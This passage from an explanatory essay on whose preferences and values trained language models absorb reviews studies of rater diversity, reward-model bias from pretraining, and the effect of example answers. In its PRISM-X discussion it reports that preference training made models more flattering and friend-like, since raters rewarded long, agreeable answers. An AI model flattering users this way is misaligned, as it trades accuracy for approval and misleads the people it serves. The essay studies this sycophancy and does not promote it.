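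Describing a person's demographics in the prompt worked worst. A fuller summary of their preferences worked better, but not as well as either trained version. The models given these descriptions also wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of why they did worse.

*PRISM-X* can't show that recruiting a diverse group made the pooled version better. The original Llama model had already gone through Meta's preference training but, unlike the other two, received no additional training. Ratings from 1,500 people in a single city might have improved it just as much. Testing the value of diversity would have required a third version trained on the same number of ratings from a less diverse group.

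A diverse group of raters also didn't prevent the model from learning to flatter. On a ten-point scale, an AI judge scored the trained versions 0.5 points higher for flattery and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Participants favored both traits, even after the researchers adjusted for answer length. The trained versions also wrote longer answers, and each additional 100 characters in a first answer went with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose it. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled version's advantage. Recruiting in more countries won't correct a preference for long, agreeable answers if people in dozens of countries share it.

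The researchers then replaced every participant with GPT-4o, which they told to play that person based on their profile. As a group, these simulated raters ranked the four models much as people had, but they predicted individual choices poorly. They picked a participant's favorite model 40% of the time when they read that person's own conversations and 32% of the time when they held their own, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings matched the model they had ranked first only 69% of the time, so even a perfect simulation could not be expected to reach 100%.

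Simulated raters also had habits that people lacked. In their own conversations, they ranked the model listed first as the best 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time. They tended to avoid subjects such as abortion and immigration to the UK, which human participants raised. A developer who used them to compare recruitment channels might measure GPT-4o's habits rather than differences between the channels. More advanced simulations may do better, as GPT-4o was already an old model by then.

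Bertie Vidgen, one of the researchers, works for Mercor, a vendor that benefits if developers conclude they need real people. The paper lists his job there but reports no competing interests. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the human study. Of the original 1,500 participants, the 530 who chose to return may have been more interested in chatbots than those who didn't.

### Whose opinions finished models reflect

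Before researchers trained models on ratings from separate groups, they mostly gave opinion questions to finished models and looked for the people whose answers matched. In the best-known early example, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave US opinion-poll questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups.

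Models trained only to predict text were closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback or examples were closer to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that these groups resembled the raters in OpenAI's InstructGPT survey. They declined to conclude that the raters were the cause, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the raters behind the models it was selling.

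Two of their other results support the same caution. AI21's model with human feedback stayed close to the models without it, so this kind of training doesn't always move a model toward the views of liberal graduates. And every model, with or without feedback, was a poor match for people over 65. OpenAI's survey had found almost no raters of that age, but this can't fully explain the mismatch, because the models without feedback had no raters at all.

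Ryan and colleagues extended the question to other countries by testing four chat models on 245 questions from international surveys, before and after each stage of training. Training moved all four closer to American opinions relative to opinions in Jordan, China and Nigeria. American raters may not explain this shift, because three of the four models had learned from comparisons made by GPT-4 rather than by recruited raters. Human raters may still have influenced those three indirectly, since GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback.

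*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used the same US poll questions on seven open reward models. They were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, almost the opposite of the 2023 result for OpenAI's models. The ranking of demographic groups by similarity was fairly consistent across the seven models, although they came from several projects with different preference data. If particular raters had determined the ranking, it would probably have varied more between projects.

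Lai and colleagues compared models with ten groups of people, defined by age, gender and region, who had labeled offensive content. When they built each model's profile from the dataset these people had labeled, the closest group depended on the model. When they used three other datasets instead, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Women from Oceania are unlikely to have made most of the preference comparisons for these models, and a model can resemble a group that had no part in its training.

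### Other causes of the same resemblance

The language model that a developer starts from also affects the preferences a reward model ends up with. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) held the preference data fixed and varied the starting model. A test of raters does the reverse. They had reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

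The researchers then trained their own reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a third family of models, Qwen, still differed from both. OpenAI's summarization project had only about 65,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues used small models and mostly one-word answers, so the threshold may be different for a full assistant. But a developer who changed both the raters and the starting model could easily attribute to the raters a difference that came from the starting model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a smaller example, in which reward models slightly favored text written by the language model they were built on.

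Example answers are another possible cause. Developers usually train a model to imitate them before training it on comparisons. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on subjects such as immigration and abortion through both stages, and found that the examples shaped those positions most. Training a small Llama model on real users' conversations with GPT-3.5 raised the probability that it would give a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on a set of machine-written examples barely changed its neutrality but made it more supportive of immigration.

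The comparisons that followed usually had less effect, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when raters had to choose between answers that were too alike. The effect also depended on the training algorithm. With the same comparisons, one algorithm raised support on questions about climate change by 0.01 and another by 0.27.

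If InstructGPT did take on its contractors' values, it may have learned them more from the example answers they wrote than from their rankings. A developer who wants to know whose values a model has learned should therefore ask who wrote the examples as well as who ranked the answers.

Prompts and instructions can have the same effect as a change of raters. Two groups with identical tastes may still produce different training data if they write their own prompts, because they may ask about different subjects, as PRISM's participants did. Instructions can also shape a model's answers. When asked about the pumpkin, InstructGPT said that nobody could accurately predict the outcome because there were too many unknown factors. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what a model knows. Someone who saw only the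 finished model might have attributed the hedging to unusually cautious raters.

A company's policy can even spread to models that other people train. Bhatia and colleagues think the Llama model became neutral about immigration because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. If so, OpenAI's decision about how its chatbot should handle controversial subjects affected a model that OpenAI had nothing to do with.

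The experiment by Ali and colleagues is evidence that raters influence a model, because it compared models with the same starting point and training method. However, a finished model's opinions are weak evidence about who its raters were.

### One task through several channels

No published experiment appears to have given the same rating task to raters from several recruitment channels and trained a separate model on each channel's data. Any claim that recruiting through Mechanical Turk, Upwork or a panel produces a model with particular values is therefore inferred from who the raters were and how they rated.

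Some developers already have data for this test. OpenAI could repeat its five-group experiment, grouping InstructGPT's raters by supplier. Anthropic could compare models trained on the choices of its Turk and Upwork workers, who used the same interface. But those workers chose their own topics, so the comparison would not separate the effect of the raters from that of their prompts.

MultiPref avoids this problem because experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs of answers. Anyone could train a separate reward model on each group's choices. *ResponseRank* used the dataset to train reward models, but to find out whether it helps to know how strongly a rater prefers an answer. PRISM's experiment, in which groups chose a model for everyone else, also came close to testing whether different raters produce a different model, but it involved no training.

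A developer who runs the missing experiment will have to decide which parts of a channel to hold fixed, including the pay and workload that gave Anthropic's Turk workers so much influence. Paying everyone by the hour and giving them equal amounts of work would test whether people from different channels have different preferences. It wouldn't measure the effect of a few fast workers supplying most of the data, which is part of what a developer gets from an open platform. Measuring that would take a second comparison, in which each channel keeps its usual pay and workload.
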